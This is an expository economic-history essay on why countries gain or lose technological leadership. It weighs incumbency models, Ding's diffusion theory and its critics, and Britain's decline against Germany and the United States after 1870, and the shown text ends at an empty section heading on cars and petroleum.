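Cardwell's law is imprecise, since "historically short" could mean thirty years or two hundred. It is consistent with both Britain's century in the lead and America's, and also with an advantage for incumbents. A leader with a two-in-three chance of keeping its lead at each transition will lead three revolutions on average before it loses, and it will almost certainly lose eventually. The law gives no reason to expect the loss at any particular transition.

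### Monopolists and challengers

A monopolist that brings out a better product loses sales of its old one, while a newcomer has no old sales to lose. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it suggests that monopolists have less reason than newcomers to innovate.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist would still innovate first if everyone knew for certain what research would produce. Suppose the firm that spends most on research is sure to get a new product. If a newcomer gets it, the two firms compete and push prices down. If the monopolist gets it, the monopoly survives and earns more than the two competitors would together. The monopolist has more to gain from winning, so it outspends the newcomer.

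Jennifer Reinganum showed a year later that uncertainty can reverse the result. A monopolist might earn 10 a year from a product that a new one would make worthless, while the new product would earn its owner 16 a year. Nobody knows when the research will succeed, and until it does, the monopolist keeps earning 10. Success would add only 6 to the monopolist's yearly income but 16 to that of a newcomer who now earns nothing, so the newcomer has more reason to hurry. The monopolist may choose to enjoy its present profits even though it knows they will end.

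Brezis and colleagues stress that their account is far from Reinganum's. Her monopolist controls its technology and makes a rational choice for itself. In their model, many British firms each choose sensibly, but the country as a whole loses because the firms share their experience.

The result for firms also doesn't automatically apply to countries. If the newcomer that displaces an old American firm is another American firm, the United States keeps its lead. Another country takes the lead only if new firms find it easier to start there, for example because old firms in the leading country persuade its government to keep newcomers out. In that case, the argument about monopolists depends on the argument about vested interests.

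### Leaders who stayed ahead

Modern leaders have usually kept their place, which is an obvious objection to all these accounts. By Perez's count, they did so in three of four transitions. The United States kept its lead twice, even though it was rich, paid high wages and had many organised lobbies.

The model's date is a reason for caution. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon first circulated it in *Leapfrogging* (1991), when Americans were alarmed about Japan, and in the published version they thought Japan might be overtaking the United States. But the United States kept the lead in information technology.

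Defenders of the model can fairly reply that its conditions were not met, since Brezis and colleagues made leapfrogging depend on them from the start. The example shows how much the third condition matters. Suppose the new technology starts at 7 for inexperienced Americans, but old skills help British workers reach 11 with it. The cost per unit is then 0.136 in Britain and 0.143 in the United States, so British firms adopt the technology and American firms cannot undercut them. To offset the wage gap, British workers must start out at least 50 per cent more productive with the new technology than Americans, and they must also exceed the 10 they reach with the old one.

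Perez's case for incumbents depends on the same point, so the two sides disagree more about how much old experience helps when the technology changes than about how leadership works. If Modelski is right that electrical science linked the American waves, that experience helped a great deal in the twentieth century.

The reply about conditions, however, leaves the model much better at explaining a past transition than at predicting the next one. Researchers can measure the wage gap beforehand and, with more difficulty, the early cost of the new technology. But how far old skills will transfer and how much the new technology will improve often become clear only after decades, when the lead has already changed hands or not.

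The reply helps Olson less. He argued that interest groups build up in stable countries, and few large countries have been as stable for as long as the United States. He would have to argue that American groups were weaker than they looked, or that they left new industries alone. Moe's version allows for this, but to test it, someone would need to measure how strong the old industries were before the new ones had won. Even then, the result might not be a rule. Mokyr, in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, holds that politics helps decide which societies lead and for how long, but also that in economic history "there are no necessary or sufficient conditions for anything".

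## The case that wide use matters more than invention

Leaders keep their place in some technological transitions and lose it in others, so incumbency is neither always an advantage nor always a handicap. Jeffrey Ding looks instead at how countries use a technology after its invention. He set out his theory in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), and then in an article and the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, both from 2024. He argues that no country can monopolise a general-purpose technology, and that the largest gains come decades after its invention and go to the country that spreads it through the most industries.

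Ding wants to explain only one outcome, a lasting lead in productivity over other great powers. In an interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), he said that he does not claim to fully explain in his book why Britain became a great power. He assumes that technology was the driving force and tries to explain how it gave Britain its economic lead.

The rival view is that countries lead by dominating leading sectors. It differs from Ding's on these points:

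| | Leading-sector view | Ding's view |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Soon after the breakthrough, while the new industry grows fastest | Decades later, when many industries have adopted the technology |
| Where the leader gets its advantage | Innovation, which earns its firms monopoly profits | Diffusion, which is faster and wider than in rival countries |
| How broad the growth is | A few new industries, with some spillovers | Many industries, which make further inventions of their own |
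| Which institutions matter | Advanced research, top experts and close ties among firms in key industries | Training for large numbers of ordinary engineers |

A technology that raises productivity slightly in many industries can add more to economic growth than one that raises it quickly in a single industry. Suppose a new industry makes up 5 per cent of an economy and its productivity grows by 10 per cent a year. It adds about 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the whole economy. A machine that raises productivity by only 1 per cent a year, but in industries that make up 60 per cent of the economy, adds 0.6 percentage points.

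### Cotton and iron

Ding first tests the two views on Britain's industrial revolution. If cotton had put Britain ahead, the gains should have come early, when cotton output was growing fastest and British mills had few competitors. But its growth slowed from the 1780s, and iron machinery spread later and into many more trades.

Ralf Meisenzahl and Joel Mokyr's *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (2012) gives some support to this reading. The industries with the fastest technical progress were small in 1760, so they added little to national growth at first. Progress also went well beyond cotton and steam, reaching brewing, paper, glass, cement, mining and shipbuilding. Better iron and engineering helped many traditional industries.

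The delay has other possible causes, however. Meisenzahl and Mokyr blame the slow growth of income per head in these decades mainly on very rapid population growth, bad weather and war. Ding's theory predicts slow growth followed by faster growth, but one would expect the same pattern in a country that was feeding many more people and fighting France.

Ding's two lists of technologies also overlap. The candidates for leading sectors are cotton, iron and steam power, and the candidates for general-purpose technologies are iron, the steam engine and the factory system. Showing that cotton faded early therefore doesn't refute the leading-sector view, since a defender could name iron as the leading sector instead. Ding also has to show that Britain gained more from using iron in other industries than from selling it, which is harder to measure.

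### Ordinary engineers

Ding argues that some countries spread a technology faster because they have better "skill infrastructure", the education and training that increase the number of people able to work with it. These people adapt known machines to new trades, install them and keep them running, and they need not be great inventors. The institutions that train them have changed over time, from the mechanics' institutes that gave night lectures to British workers to university computer science departments.

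Meisenzahl and Mokyr describe the same kind of people in eighteenth-century Britain. They separate major inventors from "tweakers", who improved and debugged inventions, and "implementers", who built, installed and repaired them. James Watt, for example, complained in 1765 that his main difficulty in building steam engines was the smiths' work, and he later depended on the ironmaster John Wilkinson to bore his cylinders accurately enough.

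A country with many tweakers and implementers can profit from inventions made elsewhere. Continental inventors created gas lighting, food canning and the continuous paper-making machine, but Britain used them first. Continental employers, in turn, recruited large numbers of British mechanics, although British law forbade skilled workers to emigrate until 1824. France had inventive people too. Around 1750 Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a slide rest, a device that holds the cutting tool steady, about forty years before Henry Maudslay built one in England.

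Meisenzahl and Mokyr assembled a database of 759 British engineers and mechanics. Most had trained as apprentices, and formal education played only a minor part. More than 40 per cent never took out a patent. Many published their work and joined public debates about technology, which would have helped new methods spread between trades. Meisenzahl and Mokyr also found that textiles differed from other industries, and they warn against drawing conclusions about the whole economy from textiles. Both points support Ding's case against cotton.

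The evidence on sharing is mixed, though. Many of those who did not patent relied on secrecy or on being first to market. The sample also favours well-known engineers, as Meisenzahl and Mokyr acknowledge, and engineers who published were more likely to leave a record. So the true share who published was probably lower than the database suggests.

The skilled base was not very broad by modern standards either. Meisenzahl and Mokyr write about the top 3 to 5 per cent of the workforce, and they doubt that the schooling of ordinary labourers made much difference. Many factory workers still could not read in 1850. The mechanics' institutes spread only from the 1820s, when apprenticeships had already been training millwrights for generations, so they fit Ding's late timing better than Britain's early start.

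### What an incumbent needs

If Ding is right, whether the leader of one technological revolution leads the next depends on how well its training and institutions suit the new technology compared with its rivals'. Ding uses this to explain both why America overtook Britain before 1914 and why it held off Japan in the 1990s.

Perez's case for incumbents and the leapfrogging model of Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon both depend on how useful old skills are with the new technology. But good training could keep a high-wage leader ahead even if its old skills were useless, because its workers would be productive with the new technology from the start. To do this in the earlier example, schools and workshops would have to raise the starting productivity of British workers from 7 to about 11.

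A government can influence training, but it can't choose which science the next technology will draw on. Training takes years to change, however, and the people who run it have their own reasons to keep teaching the old skills. Olson's interest groups could therefore matter in Ding's theory too, by slowing the training of a new kind of engineer.

### Decentralised states

Daniel Drezner, the political scientist who summed up the leading-sector view, argued in *State structure, technological leadership and the maintenance of hegemony* (2001) that centralised states are bad at fostering innovation, especially when they are already technological leaders, because their officials are more likely to make mistakes and no regional or local government can reverse them. He compared Britain with Germany in the late nineteenth century and Japan with the United States in the 1980s and 1990s. In both pairs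 the more centralised country, Britain or Japan, did well at first and then faltered. Drezner concluded that a decentralised state is necessary for staying at the technological frontier.

Two pairs of countries are little evidence that a condition is necessary. The first pair supports the claim only partly, because Germany did not overtake Britain in overall productivity before the First World War.

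Mark Zachary Taylor, another political scientist, statistically tested the wider claim that decentralised states innovate more. *Political decentralization and technological innovation* (Taylor 2007) lists the reasons scholars give for it. They argue that several governments try out more ideas than a single government would, compete for investors, and know local conditions better. Interest groups also find it harder to capture many governments than one.

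Taylor first compared patents per head in rich democracies from 1978 to 1995. Australia, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States represented decentralised states, and Finland, France, Britain, New Zealand and Sweden represented centralised ones. The gap between the groups never reached 10 per cent, and the lead switched between them several times. Taylor then looked at countries that had decentralised. Spain did so continuously from 1975 to 1995, and its relative rate of innovation hardly changed.

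The main test covered about 70 countries over the same two decades. Taylor measured innovation by patents, scientific publications and high-technology exports, and weighted the patents and publications by how often later work cited them. He measured decentralisation in several ways, from whether a state was federal to an index of how many independent branches of government can veto a policy and how far their parties disagree. He allowed for the size of each country's economy, its level of development and how democratic it was. With one exception, decentralisation made no statistically significant difference to innovation.

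The exception is rich countries, where a rise of 0.1 on the veto index, which runs from 0 to 1, went with 33.6 per cent more patent citations. Taylor calls this effect fairly small, but a third more citations seems substantial, and rich countries are the ones that compete for technological leadership. However, the result appeared with only one of his measures of decentralisation and in a small group of countries, so it may reflect how he picked the sample.

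Taylor's design also makes it harder to find support for Drezner's claim. He gave the United States its own term in the equations because it is so unusual, which removes the most successful decentralised state from the comparison. His data cover only twenty years, whereas Drezner's claim is about keeping a lead over the long run, and Taylor admits that he can't rule out slower effects. His counterexamples do more damage to the claim. France, Sweden, Israel and Finland are centralised and innovate at or near the frontier, so decentralisation can't be strictly necessary for innovating there. It may still help a country that has nobody to copy.

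### Rivalry between states

Taylor noticed that countries with higher military spending tended to innovate more, and suspected that threats from abroad matter more than the structure of government. Helen Milner of Princeton and Sondre Solstad of *The Economist* pursue a similar idea in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021). They ask why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others.

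Like Mokyr, they start from the people who lose by a new technology and lobby against it. A government has reason to overrule them when falling behind other countries is dangerous. Milner and Solstad argue that the danger is greater when power is spread more evenly, because evenly matched countries are more likely to end up in a confrontation. In their model the government chooses a level of support for a new technology, s, between 0 and 1, that maximises

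3V(s) + F(s) + C(s)

F, the established firms' payoff from the policy, falls as support (s) rises, while C, the consumers' payoff, rises. V, the expected result of disputes with other countries, improves as the country becomes more advanced. V counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses a dispute. When power is less concentrated, extra support improves V by more, so the government chooses a higher s, and even the firms that dislike the new technology have less reason to fight it.

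They tested this on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country and year they took the percentage change in the number of units per person. They dropped a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that sending fewer telegrams after the arrival of the telephone didn't count as backwardness. To measure how concentrated power was, they took each country's average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel output, and energy use. With n countries whose shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, the measure is

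concentration = √[(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ² − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]

Four countries with equal shares would score 0. If one had 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, the score would be 0.6. The actual scores were between 0.22 and 0.42.

Adoption was faster when power was less concentrated. A one-standard-deviation fall in concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, raised the expected growth in use from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year, an increase of about 31 per cent. This difference was larger than those for war, civil war or a change towards democracy. The result held for great powers alone, and when iron, steel and energy were left out of the measure of power. Earlier changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round.

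The evidence is weaker than the main test's 82,567 observations suggest, because concentration has only one value a year for the whole world. The number of independent observations is much closer to the number of years. Milner and Solstad therefore repeated the test on 188 yearly averages, and concentration alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the pace of adoption. But the estimated effect shrank by about a third once they allowed for the spread of democracy, and other slow changes over two centuries could have a similar influence.

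Sweden's railways show how war can push a state to adopt a technology it already knows about. The Swedish parliament had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years, partly out of fear that they might spread cholera, and private schemes in the 1840s had failed. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament agreed to large public investment. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the minister of finance, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 per cent of government revenue on building them. The military use of railways was well known before 1853, so a new discovery can't explain parliament's change of mind.

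Milner and Solstad say they are not explaining why one country adopts technology faster than another, but their result suggests a danger for a leader. If its lead is so large that nobody threatens it, its government has less reason to overrule industries that resist change. They did not test whether such leaders later lose their lead.

### Ding's critics

The fullest criticism of Ding is the *Asia Policy* roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (October 2025), in which Drezner, David Kang, Victor Seow, and Xinyue Wei with Etel Solingen reviewed the book and Ding replied. All the reviewers thought it was right to pay more attention to diffusion.

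Wei and Solingen objected that Ding does not say in advance which training systems are good. If we call a country's training effective because the technology spread there, the explanation is circular. Moe's account of vested interests has the same problem. Ding conceded that he had not specified the exact arrangements, but answered that they served the same function in every case, widening the supply of engineers with the relevant skills. That reply helps only if someone can count those engineers before the outcome is known. Ding's book partly addresses this with a statistical comparison of many countries, which tests whether those with better training in software engineering made more use of computers.

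Seow, a historian of technology, raised the related problem that governments and scholars have to decide what counts as successful uptake, and that technical systems that look coherent from a distance are often uneven and overstated. A count of machines, for instance, does not show whether anyone maintains them.

Drezner thought the theory was useful mainly in hindsight. He argued that knowing general-purpose technologies matter more than leading sectors doesn't help anyone choose a policy unless we can identify those technologies before they spread. Ding pointed to the work of Sergio Petralia, who estimates how general a technology is by counting how many different classes of patents use its vocabulary. These counts can show that a technology is already appearing in many fields, but not how much it will raise productivity, because that depends on what happens over the following decades.

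Drezner wrote that if a change of leadership begins decades before it shows in the statistics, even the most far-sighted politicians have little incentive to act in time. Ding cited the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 American law that subsidises semiconductors, as an example of long-term investment, provided that the government carries them out in full. He added that leaders can also learn from research what to avoid, such as turning away foreign students who would add to the supply of engineers.

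Drezner's most serious complaint was that the book leaves out politics. New technologies create losers, and Ding says little about how a country overcomes their opposition. Ding accepted that this needs more work and suggested part of an answer. The benefits of wide diffusion are scattered over many industries, while those of supporting a single leading sector go to a small group. By Olson's logic the small group will lobby harder, so governments will tend to spend too much on star industries and too little on training. Ding thought that decentralised systems of science and education might respond better to new demands for skills. That brings his theory close to Drezner's 2001 argument, for which Taylor's test gives only weak support.

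Kang objected that Japan never had a realistic chance of matching the American economy because its population was far smaller, while China could match it with a quarter of America's output per head. On this view, population explains Japan's failure at least as well as slow diffusion does. Ding replied that he measures power by economic size and efficiency together, and that population alone is a poor guide because a large population also places heavy burdens on a state. He put Japan's peak in the early 1990s at about 85 per cent of American output per head and 71 per cent of total American output. China's total output is now around 65 per cent of America's.

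Ding's two figures for Japan are inconsistent. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85 per cent of American output per head would give it about 43 per cent of American total output. Ding's figure for total output is higher, probably because the yen was very strong in the mid-1990s. If 43 per cent is closer to the truth, Japan was further from overtaking the United States than Ding allows, and its failure to do so is weaker evidence for his theory. Kang's argument does not affect the claim about productivity itself, because a small country can be more productive than a large one.

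## Steam to steel: how Britain lost its lead

Britain after 1870 is the only clear case in the industrial record of a leading country losing its place, so every explanation of why leadership shifts has to account for it. Britain had led in cotton, and it pulled further ahead in the previous transition, when steam power and railways spread from the 1830s. In Maddison's figures, reprinted by Brezis and colleagues, British income per head was 14 per cent above the Dutch level and 22 per cent above the American in 1820, and 17 and 27 per cent above them in 1870.

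Locomotives and engines needed coal, iron and people who could work metal accurately, and British mills and mines already employed such people. Ding thinks France failed to absorb the new machinery mainly because it had too few mechanical engineers. Britain's existing skills carried over to the new industries, as Perez's argument for incumbents requires. The age of steel is harder to interpret, because Britain lost different things to Germany and to the United States.

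### What Britain lost, and to whom

Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 22.9 per cent in 1880 to 13.6 per cent in 1913, and by the early 1890s the United States and Germany were each making more steel than Britain. Crafts estimates that growth in British output per hour slowed from 2.06 per cent a year in 1856–1873 to 1.18 per cent in 1873–1899 and 0.84 per cent in 1899–1913. The German rate meanwhile rose to 1.89 per cent.

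Both rivals had more people than Britain by then, so they could pass it in output without being better at anything. Productivity is the more telling comparison. Broadberry and Irwin (2004), in *Labor Productivity in the United States and the United Kingdom*, estimated it for the United States decade by decade, and their figures are surprising (Britain = 100 throughout):

| United States | 1840 | 1870 | 1880 | 1890 | 1910 |
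|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, manufacturing | 239 | 183 | 170 | 194 | 202 |
| Output per worker, services | 85 | 77 | 104 | 104 | 119 |
| Output per worker, agriculture | 78 | 92 | 104 | 97 | 109 |
| Output per worker, whole economy | 94 | 94 | 98 | 100 | 125 |
| Income per head | 70 | 68 | 79 | 84 | 113 |

The American productivity advantage in factories was larger in 1840 than in 1910, so the United States overtook Britain mainly because of changes in other parts of the economy. The largest gain was in transport and utilities, where American workers were 12 per cent less productive than British workers in 1870 and 91 per cent more productive in 1910. Broadberry and Irwin trace this to high-volume, low-margin methods that began on the railroads and spread to steamship lines, city trams and the telephone.

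Americans were also leaving farming, where the average worker produced much less than in other sectors. Agriculture employed 48 per cent of American workers in 1869 and 30 per cent in 1909. In Britain the share was already down to 22 per cent by 1871. Broadberry and Irwin's data suggest, roughly, that the movement of workers between sectors from 1870 to 1910 would have raised output per worker by about 17 per cent in the United States and about 3 per cent in Britain, even if output per worker within each sector had stayed at its level of about 1850. That difference accounts for a little under half of America's gain on Britain in output per worker.

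American income per head lagged behind because a smaller share of Americans worked. Children made up more of the American population, and in 1870 the labour force was 32 per cent of the population in the United States, compared with 44.5 per cent in Britain.

German income per head rose from 56 per cent of the British level in 1871 to only 74 per cent in 1913, or about 70 per cent if income from investments abroad is included. The movement of workers out of agriculture added an estimated 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth in Germany, compared with 0.06 in Britain. Broadberry (1998), in *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?*, followed both countries to 1990 and found that they passed Britain largely by moving workers out of agriculture and improving their services.

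The size of Germany's lead in manufacturing is harder to settle. Broadberry and Burhop's *Comparative Productivity in British and German Manufacturing Before World War II* (2007) compares physical output per worker in industries that employed a little over a quarter of each country's factory workers. It puts Germany 5 per cent ahead overall in about 1907. Germany led by 39 per cent in metals and engineering and 14 per cent in chemicals, but was 18 per cent behind in textiles and 33 per cent behind in food, drink and tobacco.

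In *The Anglo-German Industrial Productivity Puzzle, 1895-1935*, Ritschl (2008) replied that Broadberry and Burhop had counted too many German workers, partly because the German figures included smaller firms than the British ones did. His corrections raise the German lead to between 20 and 28 per cent. In *Resolving The Anglo-German Industrial Productivity Puzzle, 1895-1935*, Broadberry and Burhop (2008) answered that the surveys they had mainly used left out most small firms, so any correction should lower the German lead. They accepted changes to four industries and settled on a lead of 8.4 per cent. Both estimates are far below the American lead of about 100 per cent.

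### Steel

British inventors supplied much of the technology for making steel in bulk. Henry Bessemer's converter of 1856 burned the impurities out of molten iron with a blast of air. It could not remove phosphorus, which makes steel brittle, until Sidney Gilchrist Thomas changed its lining in the 1870s. His "basic" process suited Germany, which had plenty of phosphorus-rich ore.

Rivals used these methods on a far larger scale. American steel output was a fifth of Britain's in 1871 and 4.6 times Britain's in 1912. On the eve of the First World War, Germany made more steel than Britain, France and Russia together.

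The historian Ulrich Wengenroth, whose work Ding draws on, thinks such totals are misleading because they combine two different products. British firms had moved towards open-hearth steel, which was made in a slower furnace and was better but more expensive. In 1890 they made about four times as much of it as German firms did. German firms made cheap Thomas steel and sold much of it abroad at dumping prices. Some of it went to Britain, where firms processed it into better steel and re-exported it.

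This is a good reason not to treat German tonnage as evidence of technical superiority. It also casts some doubt on the German lead in output per worker in 1907, since a comparison based on tons favours whoever makes the plainer steel. But 1890 is early, and this defence of British steelmaking is weaker in a comparison with the United States. By 1910 the United States was making almost twice as much basic steel alone as Britain made of all kinds.

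### Dyes and electricity

Britain's clearest defeat was in dyes. Chemists in Britain discovered the first aniline dye, a violet, but German firms perfected the process and made it profitable. World output of dyestuffs grew more than fortyfold between 1876 and 1913. By then Germany produced 140,000 tons a year, more than 85 per cent of the total. Crafts thinks the responsiveness of German universities may have been a key reason for Germany's success.

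The defeat was also limited in scope. The United States had only seven dyemakers in 1914, when it already led the world in productivity. The greater gains from chemistry came later, when food processors, oil refiners, glassmakers and others adopted chemical methods. American universities, led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), helped by making chemical engineering a separate discipline. They taught it as a set of basic operations, such as condensing and crystallising, that recur in many industries. Germany did not treat it as a separate subject until after the Second World War. Even so, Ding reports that the American chemical industry contributed only 7 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity in the 1920s, although it had employed 40 per cent of the country's research scientists in 1920.

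Britain kept up in electrical invention, but its firms and towns were slow to put it to use. Charles Parsons demonstrated a practical steam turbine in 1884, and Britain, France, Germany and the United States all opened their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884. Yet in 1892 Britain's electrical engineers passed a resolution that praised the country's inventors but called the practical development of electricity "in a backward condition". The United States had ten times as many miles of electric tramway as any other country in 1900, and more than twice the alternating-current generating capacity of any rival in 1912–13. Germany ranked second on both measures.

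Factory electrification, however, came too late to explain why America moved ahead. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the horsepower in American factories in 1899, when the United States had already overtaken Britain. The share reached 25 per cent in 1909 and 55 per cent in 1919. Electric trams may have contributed earlier to American gains in transport, but Britain's slow adoption of electricity matters mainly for what happened after 1914.

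### American machines

Ding gives most of the credit to machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal. American factories lined up machines that each did one operation, and so made parts identical enough to fit together without filing. The method spread from clocks and guns to sewing machines, reapers, bicycles, typewriters and eventually cars. In 1907 American industry used more than twice as much horsepower per hour worked as British industry and about 2.8 times as much as German industry.

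British machine tools were better made than American ones throughout the period, so here too the American lead was in using machines. British engineers who toured the United States in the 1850s noticed how readily Americans turned to machinery in almost every trade. Broadberry and Wagner, in *Human Capital and Productivity in Manufacturing during the Twentieth Century*, contrast American firms, which mass-produced standard goods and developed their managers, with British and German firms, which relied on craft production and skilled workers.

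Ding's account does not explain why American factories were already far more productive than British ones in 1840, when the machine tool industry barely existed. He dates the decisive spread of the new methods from about 1880, and the American advantage in manufacturing productivity did grow after that, from 70 to 102 per cent. But this growth can explain only a small part of how the United States overtook Britain. Without it, American factory workers would have produced about 16 per cent less in 1910. Because manufacturing accounted for less than a quarter of national income, output in the whole economy would have been about 4 per cent lower, and the average American worker would still have produced about 20 per cent more than the average British one.

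That estimate leaves out the gains the machines brought elsewhere, for instance by making reapers and locomotives cheaper. It also leaves out the growth of manufacturing itself, whose share of American workers rose from 11 per cent in 1849 to 22 per cent in 1909. Even so, most of the American gain came on the railways, in shops and offices, and from people leaving farms. Ding is probably right that wide use mattered more than invention, but he gives machine shops too much of the credit.

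### Did British businessmen fail?

Victorian writers blamed British businessmen for the country losing its lead, and the historian David Landes later agreed, arguing that a lack of enterprise made British firms slow to adopt new technology. Deirdre McCloskey answered in 1970 that Britain had grown as fast as its resources and the available technology allowed. She argued that more investment at home would have run into diminishing returns, and that any firm that kept choosing badly would have lost out to its competitors.

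McCloskey's *Economic Maturity and Entrepreneurial Decline* defended the iron and steel industry, traditionally the prime example of failure. Critics had singled out its neglect of the basic process, but later work by Wengenroth and Broadberry found that British steelmakers had good reason to adopt the process late. Other studies reached similar conclusions about coal, steamships and cotton, where Lancashire firms kept using the older spinning mule for most of their output.

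The one well-established failure was in soda, where British firms kept using the Leblanc process after the cheaper Solvay process became available. These firms belonged to a cartel, which fits McCloskey's view that competition kept other industries efficient. Crafts and two colleagues later found inefficiency in the railways, where competition was also weak and shareholders had little control over managers. They estimated that the typical large railway company's costs in 1900 were 10.2 per cent above the feasible minimum. Across the industry, the excess came to about 1 per cent of national income.

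Brunt's *Entrepreneurial Failure*, a set of teaching notes, lists the main replies. Peter Temin, writing on iron and steel, argued that demand was the problem. Foreign countries were industrialising behind tariffs, so British firms' markets stopped growing and the firms had little reason to build new plants. Bernard Elbaum accepted much of this but blamed the structure of the industry, whose many small firms could not easily respond. Around 1980 Martin Wiener restated the Victorian complaint, arguing that business families had come to prefer the Church, the army and gentlemanly pursuits.

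Another reply to McCloskey distinguishes managers from entrepreneurs. A manager chooses the best furnace for the firm as it is, while an entrepreneur might merge several firms to make a much larger furnace profitable. McCloskey's evidence would then show only that Britain had competent managers. The defenders answer that company law made mergers difficult. The distinction is useful, but it makes the charge of entrepreneurial failure almost impossible to refute, because critics can always imagine a reorganisation that nobody attempted. Mokyr raises a deeper problem in *Entrepreneurship and the Industrial Revolution in Britain*. Enterprise may cause economic progress, or people may become enterprising when new techniques and markets give them a chance.

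The critics also accused the City of London of failing to fund industry. British investors put about a third of their savings abroad, but studies of the returns suggest that they would have earned less by investing in new industries at home instead. The large German banks, long held up as the better model, made little difference to the firms they had close ties with.

McCloskey's weakest claim was that British productivity grew about as fast as American productivity. By Crafts's figures, American output per worker grew by 2.11 per cent a year between 1874 and 1899 and by 1.72 per cent a year between 1899 and 1913, about twice the British rate. Crafts (1977) sided with the critics in *Victorian Britain Did Fail*. By 2020 he had concluded that there was no massive failure, though he still thought McCloskey had glossed over real weaknesses.

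Evidence from individual industries mostly supports the defenders of British firms, which usually chose sensibly given the prices, markets and skills around them. It does not explain why conditions in other countries favoured the new methods more.

### Wages, lobbies and engineers

In the leapfrogging model of Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, a country can lose its lead even though its firms choose sensibly, because high wages and long experience with the old technology make the new one too expensive at first. The finding that British firms chose rationally fits this model well, and so does Germany's low income. But cheap labour alone would not have produced German success in dyes, which depended on trained chemists. Soda doesn't fit either, because British firms in the model reject a technology that would cost them more, and the Solvay process would have cost them less.

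The model can't explain how America overtook Britain, because American industry paid higher wages, and these may even have helped. The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued that cheap American land drew workers away from industry and made labour scarce, which pushed manufacturers towards labour-saving machines. On this account, high wages were a reason to adopt new methods. In the model, labour is the only input and the new technology at first needs more of it per unit, whereas many of the new American machines needed less. Habakkuk's argument is hard to square with the fact that American industry did not use more capital per worker overall in the nineteenth century. His defenders reply that most capital was buildings, and that machinery was what mattered.

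Vested interests, such as the soda cartel, had some effect in Britain. According to Broadberry, resistance from workers and lower levels of education slowed the arrival of American office methods in Britain in the twentieth century. But the most visible campaign to protect old industries failed when voters heavily defeated Joseph Chamberlain and his allies, who wanted tariffs, in 1906. By one estimate, Chamberlain's tariff would have moved about 150,000 workers into textiles and 45,000 into farming, but only 241 into chemicals.

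Germany and the United States gave way to lobbies more than Britain did. In 1913 the average tariff on manufactured imports was 13 per cent in Germany and 44 per cent in the United States, and Germany protected its farmers more than its factories. German steelmakers also had cartels, which one economic historian thinks encouraged investment in large plants. If lobbies decided which country led, Britain should have done better than it did.

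There is stronger evidence that Britain trained too few engineers and scientists. In 1910 British universities had 3,000 students of science and technology, while German universities had 25,000. In 1906 the United States had about ten times as many engineering students as Britain, with about twice the population. It had six engineering schools in 1862, when Congress passed the Morrill Act to support colleges, and 126 in 1917. Crafts, who judges Britain leniently on most other counts, regards its weak research and technical education as its main failing and thinks the government should have spent more on both.

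Student numbers exaggerate the gap, since British engineers mostly learned through apprenticeship and night school. In 1910, 0.9 per cent of the British workforce was highly skilled, compared with 0.6 per cent of the German workforce. Britain seems to have been short of scientists and college-trained engineers in particular. That fits the industries where it did worst, since dyes needed research chemists and electricity needed people who could apply it in one trade after another.

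Training explains less well how America overtook Britain. The six schools of 1862 can't have created a manufacturing advantage that was larger in 1840 than it ever was afterwards. They may have helped to keep it, because American factories had to improve as fast as British ones. Ding cites a study of American counties which found that those with more engineers in 1880 were more industrialised decades later, and that the effect on incomes was stronger than the effect on patents. This is the best evidence that engineers mattered more for spreading methods than for inventing them, but it doesn't rule out that engineers had moved to places that were already about to grow.

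Too little technical training is the best supported of the three explanations. It explains much of Britain's decline relative to Germany and probably its slow use of electricity, but not most of the American gain in services and from the decline of farming.

### Size and resources

Crafts attributes the American lead to conditions in the United States, not to British mistakes. The country had a much larger home market, cheap energy and abundant materials, and its engineers developed methods that exploited all three. Many of these methods would have been unprofitable in Britain. Car makers, for example, could not mass-produce for a British market that was smaller and more working-class. A large market also made research more profitable. American firms spent perhaps 0.25 per cent of national income on it in the early twentieth century, while British firms spent about 0.02 per cent of a smaller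 income. Broadberry and Irwin also point to the opening of large iron ore fields near Lake Superior around 1890, which made American iron and steel cheap enough to export in quantity.

Resources can't fully explain the American gain, because much of it came in services, which use little ore. Market size may have mattered in services too, since high-volume railways need a great deal of traffic. These causes are hard to separate because the United States had the market, the ore, the machines and the engineers all at once, and no other country had the market and the ore without the machines and the engineers. Even the engineering schools depended partly on America's abundant land, because the Morrill Act funded colleges by giving the states federal land to sell.

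The comparison of American counties avoids part of this problem, since every county belonged to the same national market. But we can't infer from it what the same engineers would have achieved in a country with a smaller market, more expensive materials and plenty of skilled craftsmen. British firms might have benefited from more engineers in chemicals and electricity. We can't determine from the record of 1870 to 1914 whether any number of engineers could have kept Britain ahead of a country with twice its population and far more land.

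## Oil and information technology: how the United States kept its lead

The large market, engineers and cheap materials that helped the United States overtake Britain helped it again when oil and cars became the centre of the next technological revolution. German engineers invented the car, and French firms made the most cars until the early 1900s. American firms then worked out how to make them cheaply enough for farmers and factory workers to buy.

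### Cars and cheap petroleum

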